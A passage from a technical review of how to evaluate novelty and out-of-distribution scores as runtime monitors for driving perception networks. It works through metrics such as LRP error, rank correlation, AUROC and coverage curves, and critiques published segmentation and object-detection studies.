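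Oksuz and colleagues propose an error that counts missed objects, false objects and badly placed boxes together:

LRP error = (sum of the location errors of the matched boxes + FP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN)

Each location error lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the detector at the junction finds the van and the cyclist with location errors of 0.2 and 0.6, misses the pedestrian and mistakes a litter bin for another pedestrian. The LRP error is (0.2 + 0.6 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.70. On an empty road, a single false box gives the maximum error of 1. The measure is undefined only when there are no objects and no boxes, and a tester can reasonably set it to 0 then.

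All of these measures rely on the annotations. Keser and Knoll found images in KITTI with distant vehicles and a bicycle that the annotators had not marked. If a detector misses such a vehicle, the miss does not add to its error, and if it finds the vehicle, the LRP error counts the detection as a false positive.

### Images, time windows and datasets

A score and an error can belong to a single image, to a few seconds of driving, or to a whole dataset.

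Testing single images comes closest to what a monitor has to do in a car, but the errors are noisy. In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (2020), Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub compute mAP for each image and set the failure limit so that the lowest *k*% count as failures. An excellent detector and a poor one therefore have the same number of failures on the images used to set the limit. A failure means only that the detector did worse than usual, which is not necessarily dangerous.

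Per-image mAP can change sharply between consecutive video frames because of a trivial change in viewpoint. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) therefore computes one mAP for every ten consecutive frames and treats a value below 0.4 as a failure. This can show that a detector performs poorly on a stretch of road, but it can hide a short failure. If each of the ten frames contains five objects and the detector misses only a pedestrian in two of the frames, recall over the window is still 48/50, or 0.96.

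A comparison of whole datasets can show developers where accuracy is likely to drop. In *Bounding Box Stability Against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization Across Environments*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) switched off random parts of a detector's features and measured how far its boxes moved. They made many sample sets by altering the images of real datasets, then compared the detector's average box stability on each set with its mAP on that set. Spearman's rank correlation was above 0.93. However, a correlation between datasets doesn't show whether a score predicts errors on individual images within a dataset, and this would also be true of a novelty score, which box stability is not. For example, if three cities have average novelties of 1, 2 and 3 and average errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the correlation between cities is perfect, even if novelty and error are unrelated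 among the images of each city.

### Rank correlation

Suppose a tester has six images with these novelty scores and errors. The error could be the share of wrong pixels or of missed objects.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Error | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Rank of the error | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Rank correlation measures whether images with higher novelty tend to have higher errors. It uses only the order of the values, so it doesn't matter that novelty and error have different units. Spearman's coefficient uses the difference *d* between an image's two ranks. Without ties, for *n* images,

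ρ = 1 − 6 · (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The differences are 0, −4, 1, 1, 0 and 2. Their squares add to 22, so ρ = 1 − 132/210 = 0.37. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean no consistent trend.

Kendall's coefficient compares images in pairs. A pair is concordant if the image with the higher novelty also has the higher error, and discordant if it has the lower error:

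τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Ten of the 15 pairs are concordant and five are discordant, so Kendall's τ = (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33. Kendall's coefficient is easier to interpret than Spearman's, because a τ of 0.33 means that the more novel image in a random pair has the higher error two times out of three. Spearman's coefficient squares the rank differences, so one badly misplaced image affects it more.

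Both coefficients ignore the size of the errors. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four images whose errors are 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72. ρ is 0.8 whether a score swaps only the first two images in the ranking or only the last two, even though confusing 0.7 with 0.72 hardly matters.

Rank correlation can be especially misleading when failures are rare, because most pairs then consist of two images that the network handled well. Suppose a score orders 98 of 100 images perfectly by error but ranks the two with the worst errors as the least novel. Spearman's coefficient is still 0.88 and Kendall's is 0.92, yet a monitor based on this score would raise the alarm for those two images last. Suppose another score ranks the two worst images as the most novel but orders the other 98 at random.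 This score would work very well as an alarm, but its Spearman coefficient would average only 0.06.

### AUROC against a failure label

Testers who care mainly about serious errors can label each image a failure or a success and compute the AUROC of the novelty score. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen success.

If an error of 0.40 or more counts as a failure, images 2, 5 and 6 are failures and images 1, 3 and 4 are successes. This gives nine pairs of a failure and a success. Images 5 and 6 have higher novelty than all three successes, but image 2 has higher novelty only than image 1. The AUROC is therefore 7/9, or 0.78. Other limits give very different values:

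| Errors that count as failures | Number of failures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 5 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 or more | 4 | 0.88 |
| 0.40 or more | 3 | 0.78 |
| 0.45 or more | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 or more | 1 | 0.20 |

With six images, a tester who chose the limit after seeing the results could report anything from a perfect score to one much worse than guessing. Large datasets are usually less sensitive. Advani and colleagues tested LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images, on 4,439 images with limits from 0.3 to 0.75 metres. They measured error as the average distance between predicted and true lanes. As the limit rose, the share of failures fell from 80% to 14%, but the AUROC of their best novelty score stayed between 0.65 and 0.74. Their error measure leaves out missed and extra lanes, so this stability applies only to the geometry of lanes that the network found. Testers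 should fix the main limit in advance and report results for several others.

AUROC also doesn't show how many warnings would be false. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of failures and 5% of successes. If 1,000 of 10,000 images are failures, the monitor gives 900 correct warnings and 450 false ones. If only 100 are failures, it gives 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones, although its AUROC is unchanged. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) warns that AUROC can hide poor performance when failures are rare, and describes an alternative, the area under the precision-recall curve with failures as the positive class.

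The area under the precision-recall curve rises when failures become more common, so it can make a failure predictor look better than it is. In their per-frame study, Rahman and colleagues tested a trained failure predictor on a detector trained on Berkeley DeepDrive images. When they moved from Berkeley images to KITTI, the detector's mAP fell from 0.50 to 0.26. The predictor's area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.60 to 0.82, while its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.59. The predictor had become worse at telling failures from successes, and the area probably rose because many more images were failures.

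An AUROC over a mixed set of images may mostly reflect differences between kinds of driving. Advani and colleagues also studied VAD, a network that plans a car's path, and counted a failure when the planned heading differed from a human driver's by more than 10 degrees. The driving command alone, such as an instruction to turn, predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.795, because they were common in turns and rare on straight roads. On strongly curved paths, every monitor they tested performed about as well as guessing.

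### Remaining error against coverage

A coverage curve shows how much error remains if the car does not rely on the network's output for the most novel images. Coverage is the share of images the tester keeps, and the remaining error is the mean error of those images. If the tester keeps the images with a novelty score *s* of at most *t*,

coverage = (images with *s* ≤ *t*) / (all images)

remaining error = (sum of the errors of images with *s* ≤ *t*) / (images with *s* ≤ *t*)

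For the six images, the table compares rejection by novelty with the best possible rejection, which removes the images with the largest errors.

| Images kept | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining error, most novel rejected | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.3125 | 0.317 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Remaining error, worst rejected | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.2875 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.20 |

Rejecting the two most novel images lowers the mean error from 0.35 to 0.3125. Rejecting the two with the largest errors would lower it to 0.2875, and rejecting two at random would leave it at 0.35 on average. Rejecting by score therefore achieves 60% of the possible improvement. It falls short because it removes image 6 instead of image 2, which has the largest error but is familiar. Rejecting more images makes the result worse, because image 2 then counts for more of the average.

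Image 2 also causes most of the weakness in the other statistics. Without it, Spearman's coefficient for the remaining five images would be 0.90, Kendall's 0.80 and the AUROC 1.00, and rejecting the two most novel images would be as good as rejecting the two worst. Image 2 would be easy to spot in a plot of error against novelty, but not from any of the summary statistics.

Zenk and colleagues recommend the coverage curve because it needs no failure limit and uses the size of each error. *ValUES* (2024) and *Better than Average* (2026) apply it to segmentation with a continuous error for each image. To compare scores, testers often use the area under the curve, or the amount by which it exceeds the area for a perfect ranking. Averaging the six values in each row of the table gives 0.31 for the score and 0.27 for a perfect ranking, an excess of 0.04.

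Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this area gives too much weight to errors on the inputs that the monitor trusts most. An error on image 2 enters five of the six averages, and its share of the average grows as other images are rejected. In total, it counts 8.7 times as much as an equal error on image 6. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the sum of the remaining errors by the number of all images, including the rejected ones, which reduces the ratio to 5 to 1.

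The curve also depends on the accuracy of the monitored model. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) points out that several networks combined usually make fewer errors than a single one, so their curve can be lower even if their confidence scores are no better at finding failures. A fair comparison of novelty scores therefore needs the same monitored model and the same images. Tied scores can also distort the curve. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes software that rejects images with equal scores one at a time, which makes part of the curve depend on an arbitrary order.

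The results for LaneSegNet show why it helps to report the error that remains after rejecting flagged images, as well as AUROC. With failures defined as errors above 0.5 metres, the best novelty score had an AUROC of 0.73, which is better than chance. At the threshold that Advani and colleagues had chosen on training data, it flagged 16% of the images, whose mean error was 0.66 metres. Rejecting these images lowered the mean error by only 5.6%, from 0.50 to 0.47 metres.

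### Counting independent drives

With so few images, a correlation can easily arise by chance. Six images can be ranked by error in 720 ways, and 169 of these give a Kendall coefficient of 0.33 or more. A value this high would therefore occur 23% of the time even if novelty and error were unrelated.

More images reduce this uncertainty, but consecutive video frames add little new information. Rønnestad and colleagues describe the nuScenes dataset as containing 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, with two annotated frames per second. That makes about 40,000 frames, but the 40 frames of a scene mostly show the same street, weather and road users. If a detector misses a parked van in one frame, it may well miss the van in the next ten.

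A standard formula gives a rough idea of the effect on an average error. If each drive has *m* frames and the errors of two frames from the same drive have a correlation of *r*, the effective number of independent frames is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · *r*)

With 100 drives of 40 frames each and *r* = 0.5, the 4,000 frames give about as much information as 195 independent ones. A confidence interval that treats all 4,000 as independent would be about 4.5 times too narrow.

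The bootstrap can account for this if testers resample whole drives. From 100 drives, they draw 100 at random with replacement, so some drives appear several times and others not at all. They then recompute the statistic, such as a rank correlation, an AUROC or a remaining error, from all the frames of the chosen drives. They repeat this a few thousand times and report the range of the middle 95% of results. Advani and colleagues resampled scenes for VAD and groups of related frames for LaneSegNet. They also kept related frames together when they divided their training data, so that no monitor could benefit from having been trained on a nearly identical frame.

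Resampling doesn't help if there are only a few drives. Suppose images 1 to 3 come from one drive and images 4 to 6 from another. A resample can contain the first drive twice, the second drive twice, or each drive once, giving Spearman coefficients of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.37 respectively. With only two drives, this narrow range isn't evidence of a precise result. Similarly, a thousand failed frames from three foggy drives are evidence about only three drives. Testers should therefore report the number of independent drives next to the number of frames, and how many of those drives contain a failure.

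## Evidence from segmentation and other per-pixel tasks

Segmentation is convenient for testing out-of-distribution scores because its datasets have labels for nearly every pixel, so researchers can measure the error on every image, including images of empty roads. They have compared scores with errors across whole datasets, single images and individual pixels. The link between scores and errors is much clearer for whole datasets than for single images.

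### Reconstruction error across five sets of images

In 2020, Löhdefink and colleagues compared reconstruction error with the accuracy of ERFNet, a small real-time segmentation network. They trained ERFNet once on Cityscapes and once on Berkeley DeepDrive, and each time they trained an autoencoder on the same images. They then measured the autoencoder's average PSNR and ERFNet's mIoU on the training and validation images of both datasets and on 200 images from KITTI. A low PSNR means a poor reconstruction, and therefore a high novelty score.

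| Test images | PSNR, trained on Cityscapes | mIoU, trained on Cityscapes | PSNR, trained on Berkeley | mIoU, trained on Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes training | 29.55 dB | 81.2% | 25.18 dB | 45.5% |
| Cityscapes validation | 28.24 dB | 66.7% | 25.13 dB | 43.9% |
| Berkeley training | 21.01 dB | 23.1% | 25.87 dB | 53.8% |
| Berkeley validation | 21.26 dB | 26.7% | 25.37 dB | 49.0% |
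| KITTI | 20.13 dB | 51.1% | 22.10 dB | 44.1% |

For the networks trained on Cityscapes, Löhdefink and colleagues report a Kendall coefficient of 0.6 between PSNR and mIoU. This matches the table: five sets make ten pairs, and in eight of them the set with the higher PSNR also has the higher mIoU, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Both exceptions involve KITTI. It has the lowest PSNR, so a monitor that relied on PSNR would rate it the riskiest of the five sets, yet ERFNet's mIoU on it is 51.1%, about twice the figure for either Berkeley set.

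For the networks trained on Berkeley DeepDrive, the coefficient is 0.8. The single exception is again KITTI, this time paired with the Cityscapes validation set, and their mIoU values differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

Coefficients this high are weak evidence with only five sets. An unrelated score would reach at least 0.6 12% of the time, because 14 of the 120 possible orders have at most two discordant pairs. It would reach at least 0.8 in five of the orders, which is 4% of the time.

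Even these percentages are too favourable, because they treat the five sets as independent. The two Berkeley sets come from the same source and have similar values in every column. The same is true of the two Cityscapes sets in the experiment that did not train on Cityscapes. Both networks also do best on the images they were both trained on, which raises the coefficient for a reason unrelated to predicting errors. Leaving out the training sets leaves only Cityscapes validation, Berkeley validation and KITTI. Kendall's coefficient for these three is 0.33 in both experiments, and half of all random orders would score at least as high.

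One pattern in the table does support the score. When ERFNet is trained on Cityscapes, its mIoU is 40 percentage points lower on the Berkeley validation images than on the Cityscapes ones, but it loses only 5 points on Cityscapes when it is trained on Berkeley images. The autoencoders' PSNR shows the same asymmetry, falling by 7 dB from Cityscapes to Berkeley and by 0.2 dB the other way. A developer without labels for the new dataset could have used the PSNR difference to judge which move was safer.

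### The earth mover's distance and its threshold

In all eight comparisons that Löhdefink and colleagues report, the earth mover's distance between two image sets' PSNR histograms matches the difference between their average PSNRs to within 0.01 dB. For example, the Berkeley validation images average 8.29 dB less than the Cityscapes training images, and the earth mover's distance between the two sets is also 8.29 dB. Löhdefink and colleagues prefer the earth mover's distance because they expect it to react less to a few unusual images than a plain average would.

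The distance equals the difference between the averages whenever the new histogram lies below the old one throughout, because all the changes then go in the same direction. The distance would add information about a mixed batch. For example, if every training image had a PSNR of 25 dB, and half of a new batch had 22 dB and the other half 28 dB, the averages would be equal but the distance would be 3 dB. None of the five sets is mixed in this way, so the distance ranks them exactly as the average does and gives the same coefficients, 0.6 and 0.8.

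Löhdefink and colleagues set a threshold at twice the distance of the validation images and treat any batch beyond it as clearly out of domain. For batches within the threshold, they expect the distance to rank the loss of mIoU correctly. Only the two Cityscapes sets fall within the Cityscapes threshold of 2.62 dB, so there is almost nothing to rank.

The Berkeley experiment is a better test. The two Berkeley sets fall within its limit of 1.02 dB, as do the Cityscapes training and validation images, at 0.68 and 0.74 dB. The distances of these four sets are in the same order as their losses of mIoU. KITTI, at 3.77 dB, is far beyond the limit. The monitor would therefore reject KITTI and accept the Cityscapes validation images, although ERFNet's mIoU is almost the same on both (44.1% on KITTI and 43.9% on Cityscapes). Löhdefink and colleagues interpret results like this as a sign that reconstruction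 is more sensitive to a change of domain than segmentation is. If so, the monitor would give early or unnecessary warnings. But it would give no warning on the Cityscapes images, where the loss of mIoU is similar to that on KITTI.

### Single images from simulated drives

*Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (Sämann and Gross, 2023) plots PSNR against mIoU for individual images instead of comparing whole datasets. The images come from Synthia, a set of computer-generated street videos showing the same routes in different seasons, weather and light.

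They monitored DeepLabV3+, a widely used segmentation network. After training it, they froze its parameters and attached a second decoder, which learned to rebuild the input image from the network's segmentation features. The reconstruction error is therefore a model-based score, unlike the error from Löhdefink and colleagues' separate autoencoder. The second decoder also has more information to work with, because the features contain a third as many numbers as the image, while that autoencoder's bottleneck contains about 1% as many.

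Sämann and Gross trained both parts on 2,392 images of two routes at dawn. The familiar test images were 1,775 dawn images of two other routes, and the unfamiliar ones were 13,921 images of those same test routes in ten different conditions, such as fog, rain, night and winter, but also spring and summer. Both sets show the same places through the same virtual camera, so the score could not separate them by differences in city or lens. But a warning about any summer day would be of little use in a car on the road. Real developers would train on many conditions, which would make familiar images harder to tell from unfamiliar ones.

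The PSNR of single images did not separate the two groups. Most dawn images had values between 18 and 22 dB, and most others between 13 and 20 dB. Sämann and Gross then averaged the PSNR over 50 consecutive frames, which reduced the spread within each condition and separated the two groups completely.

Synthia has five frames a second, so 50 frames take ten seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 140 metres. Sämann and Gross expect a higher frame rate to shorten this time, but the reduction may be small, because frames recorded closer together are more alike and averaging them removes less of the variation. The 1,775 dawn images make only about 35 separate windows of 50 frames, all from two routes, so the perfect separation is based on few independent examples.

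DeepLabV3+ was much less accurate in the unfamiliar conditions than at dawn, but Sämann and Gross could not infer an image's mIoU from its PSNR alone. One reason is that PSNR values overlap between conditions, so an image with a PSNR of 19 dB could be a dawn image that the network segments well or an image from another condition that it segments badly.

The score predicted mIoU no better within each group. For the dawn images, the regression line of mIoU on PSNR had a slope of about 0.001 per dB. If mIoU is measured from 0 to 1, the line rises by only 0.4 percentage points over the 4 dB range that contains most dawn images. For the unfamiliar images the slope was negative, so images that the decoder rebuilt better tended to have lower mIoU. This may be because dark and foggy images can be easy to rebuild but hard to segment.

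The slope does not show how closely the points follow the line, and Sämann and Gross do not report a correlation coefficient, so PSNR might order the dawn images by mIoU somewhat better than the slope suggests. This would hardly matter for a monitor, because a typical difference in PSNR would still correspond to a negligible difference in mIoU. Averaging over 50 frames made the slope for dawn images steeper, so longer windows may show a link that is not visible in single frames. However, the line here would be fitted to very few independent windows.

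### Filtering Indian street images by similarity to Cityscapes

The filtering experiment by Keser and colleagues used real images and a much better novelty score, the density that a normalizing flow fitted to Cityscapes assigns to Grounding DINO features. They tested three DeepLabv3+ networks trained on Cityscapes, with ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and MobileNetV3 encoders, the last of which is designed for devices with little computing power. They ran the networks on the Indian Driving Dataset, which contains urban, rural and motorway scenes. They then ranked the images by density and measured accuracy on the 75%, 50% and 25% most like Cityscapes.

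| Images kept | ResNet-50 mIoU | ResNet-50 mean accuracy | ResNet-101 mIoU | ResNet-101 mean accuracy | MobileNetV3 mIoU | MobileNetV3 mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43.58 | 62.84 | 45.85 | 65.10 | 34.22 | 52.25 |
| 75% | 44.73 | 63.62 | 46.81 | 65.81 | 35.40 | 53.32 |
| 50% | 46.86 | 64.82 | 48.35 | 66.54 | 36.59 | 54.11 |
| 25% | 49.38 | 65.19 | 50.52 | 66.42 | 38.36 | 54.02 |

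The mIoU of every network rises at every step. All the images come from one dataset, so the rise cannot be due to the score separating Indian images from German ones. Keser and colleagues conclude from this result that the score detects error-prone images.

The gains are small for the number of images rejected. With ResNet-50, mIoU is 43.6 on all the images and 49.4 on the most familiar quarter, so discarding three out of four images closes about a tenth of the gap to 100. The gap shrinks by 9% for ResNet-101 and 6% for MobileNetV3. Replacing MobileNetV3 with ResNet-101 raises mIoU by 11.6 points without discarding any images, nearly three times the gain from applying the strictest filter to MobileNetV3.

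Mean accuracy is the share of a class's pixels that the network labels correctly, averaged over the classes. It rises with mIoU for the first two steps. At the last step it gains only 0.37 points for ResNet-50 and falls slightly for the other two networks, while mIoU rises by about 2 to 2.5 points. False positives lower a class's IoU but not its accuracy. Because mean accuracy barely changed at the last step, the higher mIoU must come mainly from fewer false positives relative to class size.

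This can happen without any improvement in the network's output, because the filter changes the mix of classes. Suppose a network correctly labels 80% of the pixels that show people, and labels 1% of all other pixels "person". If people cover 200 of 10,000 pixels, there are 160 true positives, 40 false negatives and 98 false positives, so the IoU is 160/298, or 0.54. If people cover 400 of the 10,000 pixels, the same two rates give 320 true positives, 80 false negatives and 96 false positives, and the IoU rises to 320/496, or 0.65.

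Images that resemble Cityscapes may well contain more of the objects that are common in Cityscapes. Keser and colleagues do not report the class mix before and after filtering, or the IoU of each class, so we cannot tell how much of the gain comes from this. The rise in mean accuracy over the first two steps suggests that the remaining images really were somewhat easier.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with other ways of choosing images, and the appendix of the longer version does not add one. Random selection would probably leave mIoU nearly unchanged, but repeated random draws would show how much it varies by chance. Selecting images by the network's own uncertainty, such as the average entropy of its class probabilities, would be more informative, because a segmentation network already computes these probabilities, whereas the novelty score needs a second large network. If entropy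 filtering raised mIoU by 10 points, the novelty score's gain of 5.8 points for ResNet-50 would look poor.

The three networks are not three independent tests. The score depends only on the input image, so the filter kept the same images for each network. The networks also share a basic design and a training set, and probably do poorly on many of the same images. The result does show that the score is related to something that makes images hard for all three, but the score could not detect an image on which only one of them fails.

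The filter's limits also differ from a threshold that a car would use, because Keser and colleagues set them by ranking the Indian images against one another, which a developer could do only after collecting images in India. At the threshold that accepts 95% of Cityscapes validation images, this score flagged practically all the Indian images, so a car would have kept almost none of them.

They expect larger gains on a more varied dataset, such as one that combines Indian and German scenes. That is likely, but larger gains there would be weaker evidence that the score predicts errors on individual images, because the filter could raise mIoU just by discarding the Indian images.

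### Rejecting pixels instead of images

A monitor can also reject parts of an image. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) computed a model-based novelty score for each pixel and discarded the network's labels for the highest-scoring pixels. The network, trained on Cityscapes, outputs 19 class probabilities for every pixel. For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to the outputs for training pixels that the network had labelled correctly, using up to a million pixels per class and at most 10,000 from any one image. A new pixel's score is the Mahalanobis distance between its 19 probabilities and the distribution for its predicted class.

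Unlike entropy, this distance accounts for which classes the network usually confuses. Suppose the network labels two pixels "person" with probability 0.5, and gives "rider" 0.4 for the first pixel and "sky" 0.4 for the second. Both pixels have the same entropy if the remaining probabilities match. But among pixels correctly labelled "person", a raised probability is probably common for "rider" and very rare for "sky", so the second pixel has the larger distance.

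The score measures how unusual the network's output is, and only indirectly how unusual the image is. Fitting it requires labels, because developers must know which training pixels the network got right. The score should be more closely linked to errors than one computed from the image alone. Like other model-based scores, however, it is unlikely to detect mistakes the network makes with high confidence.

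Henriksson and colleagues define risk as 1 minus the IoU over the pixels they keep, and coverage as the share of labelled pixels for which they keep a prediction. An invented example shows how rejection lowers the risk. A network finds 800 of 1,000 car pixels and wrongly labels another 100 pixels "car". The IoU is 800/1,100, so the risk is 27%. The monitor then rejects 50 of the 800 correct pixels, 150 of the 200 missed ones and 80 of the 100 false ones. The IoU of the remaining pixels is 750/820, so the risk falls to 9%.

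The 150 missed pixels no longer count as errors, although they still show a car. Rejecting them helps only if the vehicle treats the unlabeled pixels as possible obstacles instead of ignoring them. Coverage can also be misleading. If people occupy 1% of an image, a monitor can reject every pixel that shows a person and still have 99% coverage.

The study covers two versions of DeepLabv3+ and PSPNet, another segmentation network. Henriksson and colleagues tested these networks on images from four datasets:

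| Dataset | Images | Where recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation set | 500 | Germany |
| KITTI-360 | 61,280 | Karlsruhe, Germany |
| Berkeley DeepDrive | 3,281 | United States |
| Berkeley DeepDrive | 362 | Israel |
| A2D2, recorded by Audi | 41,277 | South-eastern Germany |

They separated the American images of Berkeley DeepDrive from the Israeli ones by their GPS coordinates. This makes it possible to compare two countries within one dataset, where annotation rules should differ less than between datasets. KITTI-360 has by far the most images, but they all come from one city, so they are much less varied than one would expect from their number.

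Henriksson and colleagues give an example safety requirement of at most 15% risk and at least 50% coverage. On the Cityscapes validation images, the networks' mIoU is between 0.80 and 0.83, which corresponds to a risk of 17% to 20% before any rejection. The networks would therefore have to reject some pixels even on familiar images to meet the 15% risk limit.

Henriksson and colleagues conclude that rejecting pixels can reduce risk drastically but lowers coverage, and that this also works on datasets the networks were not trained on. Their result supports using an output-based distance to find wrong pixels, but it does not show that unfamiliar images cause the errors. For example, pixels along the edges of objects often have mixed class probabilities even in images of ordinary streets, and rejecting them would raise the IoU on any dataset.

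Their definition of "in-distribution" also limits what the study can show about novelty. They count a dataset as in-distribution if some threshold meets both safety requirements, which means that the network makes few enough errors on it after rejection. Because this definition ties familiarity to low error, the classification of datasets cannot be evidence that one predicts the other.

### Agreement about datasets and about images

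Dataset-level results consistently show that segmentation networks are usually less accurate in unfamiliar surroundings. Whichever dataset ERFNet was trained on, it was less accurate on the other two, and DeepLabV3+ did far worse on Synthia in conditions other than dawn. Two other studies together indicate how large the loss can be. Henriksson and colleagues report an mIoU of 80.9% for DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101 on the Cityscapes validation images, while Keser and colleagues measured 45.9% for a network of the same design on the Indian Driving Dataset. This 35-point gap is only a rough guide, because the two groups may have used different trained versions and the datasets have different annotation rules.

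A novelty score can detect a change this large, but the results for KITTI show that the size of the rise in the score is a poor guide to how much accuracy falls. A developer who plans to use a network in a new country can reasonably treat a high average score as a reason to label some local images and measure accuracy on them, but the score cannot replace that measurement.

A score that recognises unfamiliar images better will not necessarily predict errors better. Hell and colleagues (2021) compared three novelty scores in CARLA, a driving simulator. One came from a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a probability distribution. According to Henriksson and colleagues, the other two worked better. These were likelihood regret, which measures how much the fit to an image improves when the autoencoder is adjusted to that image alone, and SSD, which uses features learned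 without labels. Keser and colleagues describe this as a result about detecting covariate shift. It is therefore evidence that the two scores are better at recognising unfamiliar images, but the three scores could rank differently if the task were to find the images with the most wrong pixels.

There is less evidence for single images, and it is less consistent. Sämann and Gross compared scores and errors image by image and found almost no link among familiar images and the opposite of the expected link among unfamiliar ones. The filtering experiment showed a weak link in the expected direction, but it compared large groups of images instead of individual ones. Keeping only the most familiar quarter of the Indian images recovered less than 5 points of ResNet-101's 35-point gap between the two datasets.

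The two results are compatible. Features from a foundation model capture more of a scene's content than a reconstruction error does, so they may be more closely related to what makes an image hard to segment. The Indian images also vary more than dawn scenes on two simulated routes. If the networks do better on motorways than in villages, and the monitor scores motorways as more similar to Cityscapes, filtering would raise mIoU even if the score were unrelated to segmentation quality within each road type. Keser and colleagues could check this with their existing data by correlating each Indian image's pixel error rate with its novelty score, separately for urban, rural and motorway scenes.

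## Evidence from object detection

Linking errors to a single score per image is harder for object detection than for segmentation. A detector can find eleven cars in an image and miss the only pedestrian, but the image gets one score for all twelve results.

Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, found on average 12 vehicles and 3 people in their daytime city images from Berkeley DeepDrive. After scaling to the detector's input width of 640 pixels, 63% of the people are less than 32 pixels tall. A person 32 pixels tall and 12 wide covers 0.17% of such an image. Whether the detector finds that person depends on a patch too small to have much influence on most whole-image scores.

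Pedestrian recall cannot be calculated for many images because they contain no pedestrians. The 1,290 daytime highway images in the same test set contain only 375 people, so at least 70% of these images have no people in them.

A detector can also output an empty list, either correctly because the road is empty or because it can no longer detect anything. Its errors depend on the confidence threshold, which does not affect an input-level novelty score.

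### Earlier tests on unknown objects

*Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) proposes a benchmark that requires a detector to estimate its uncertainty about the whole scene, give its boxes confidence scores that match their quality, and remain accurate under domain shift. The benchmark checks whether the scene uncertainty separates familiar images from out-of-distribution ones. It measures errors on known objects separately, through accuracy and calibration. A detector could therefore do well on every part even if its scene uncertainty did not rank familiar images by the detector's errors on them.

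Work on LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, also began with unknown objects. Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, adapted several out-of-distribution scores to LiDAR detectors and tested them on KITTI scans with generated objects of unfamiliar kinds. The best score for recognising these objects varied with the type of object. The study did not test whether detectors miss more cars and pedestrians when the scores are high.

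### Degraded images and unfamiliar objects

Unfamiliar objects and degraded images cause different errors. An unfamiliar object doesn't make the cars around it harder to detect, but blur, noise or heavy rain can hide the outlines of known objects anywhere in the image. The detector then misses cars and pedestrians it would otherwise have found.

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) argues that image degradation and scene novelty need separate monitors. A general novelty score may flag a sharp image of an unfamiliar scene and pass a degraded image of a familiar one. Degradation is also narrower than covariate shift, which includes changes such as a new city that alter how scenes look without removing detail from the image.

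Becker and colleagues' monitor is a small network attached to several layers of a trained detector, so its output is a model-based score. The network combines the features from these layers into one vector per image. To train it, they apply the same sequence of degradations, such as blur followed by noise, to two different clean photographs. They train the network to give these two images similar vectors and to give images with different degradations dissimilar ones. Because the two photographs share only their degradations, the network learns to represent these and ignore the content. To teach it finer distinctions, they also crop the middle of each degraded image and enlarge it, which lowers its resolution, and train the network to separate the vector of the enlarged crop from that of the full degraded image.

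The novelty score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between an image's vector and a reference vector that represents clean training images. The detector stays unchanged. The monitor adds about 0.7 milliseconds to the 4.9 milliseconds of computing time for YOLOv10-m, a medium-sized real-time detector.

Becker and colleagues tested whether the score separates clean photographs from degraded ones. They applied a standard set of artificial corruptions, at five levels of severity, to the validation images of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The table gives the AUROC at three of those levels.

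| Score | Mildest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizing flow on detector features | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Confidence of the top three boxes | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Activation histograms | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| BRISQUE, a measure of image quality | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Classifier trained on clean and degraded images | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
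| Degradation manifold | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The manifold did best at every level of degradation. At a practical threshold that passes 95% of clean images, it misses 26% of the most mildly degraded images and 9% of the most strongly degraded ones. Activation histograms, which record how strongly the detector's internal units respond, miss 89% and 40%.

The comparison favours the manifold, however, because it was trained on degraded images as well as clean ones, while the out-of-distribution scores used only clean images. The classifier in the table used the same detector features and degraded training images as the manifold, but was trained only to tell clean images from degraded ones. It accounts for most of the manifold's lead over the best out-of-distribution score at the mildest level of degradation, and over a third at the strongest. BRISQUE, which works on pixels and uses no information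 from the detector, also beat all the out-of-distribution scores at the mildest level.

### Artificial corruption and lost accuracy

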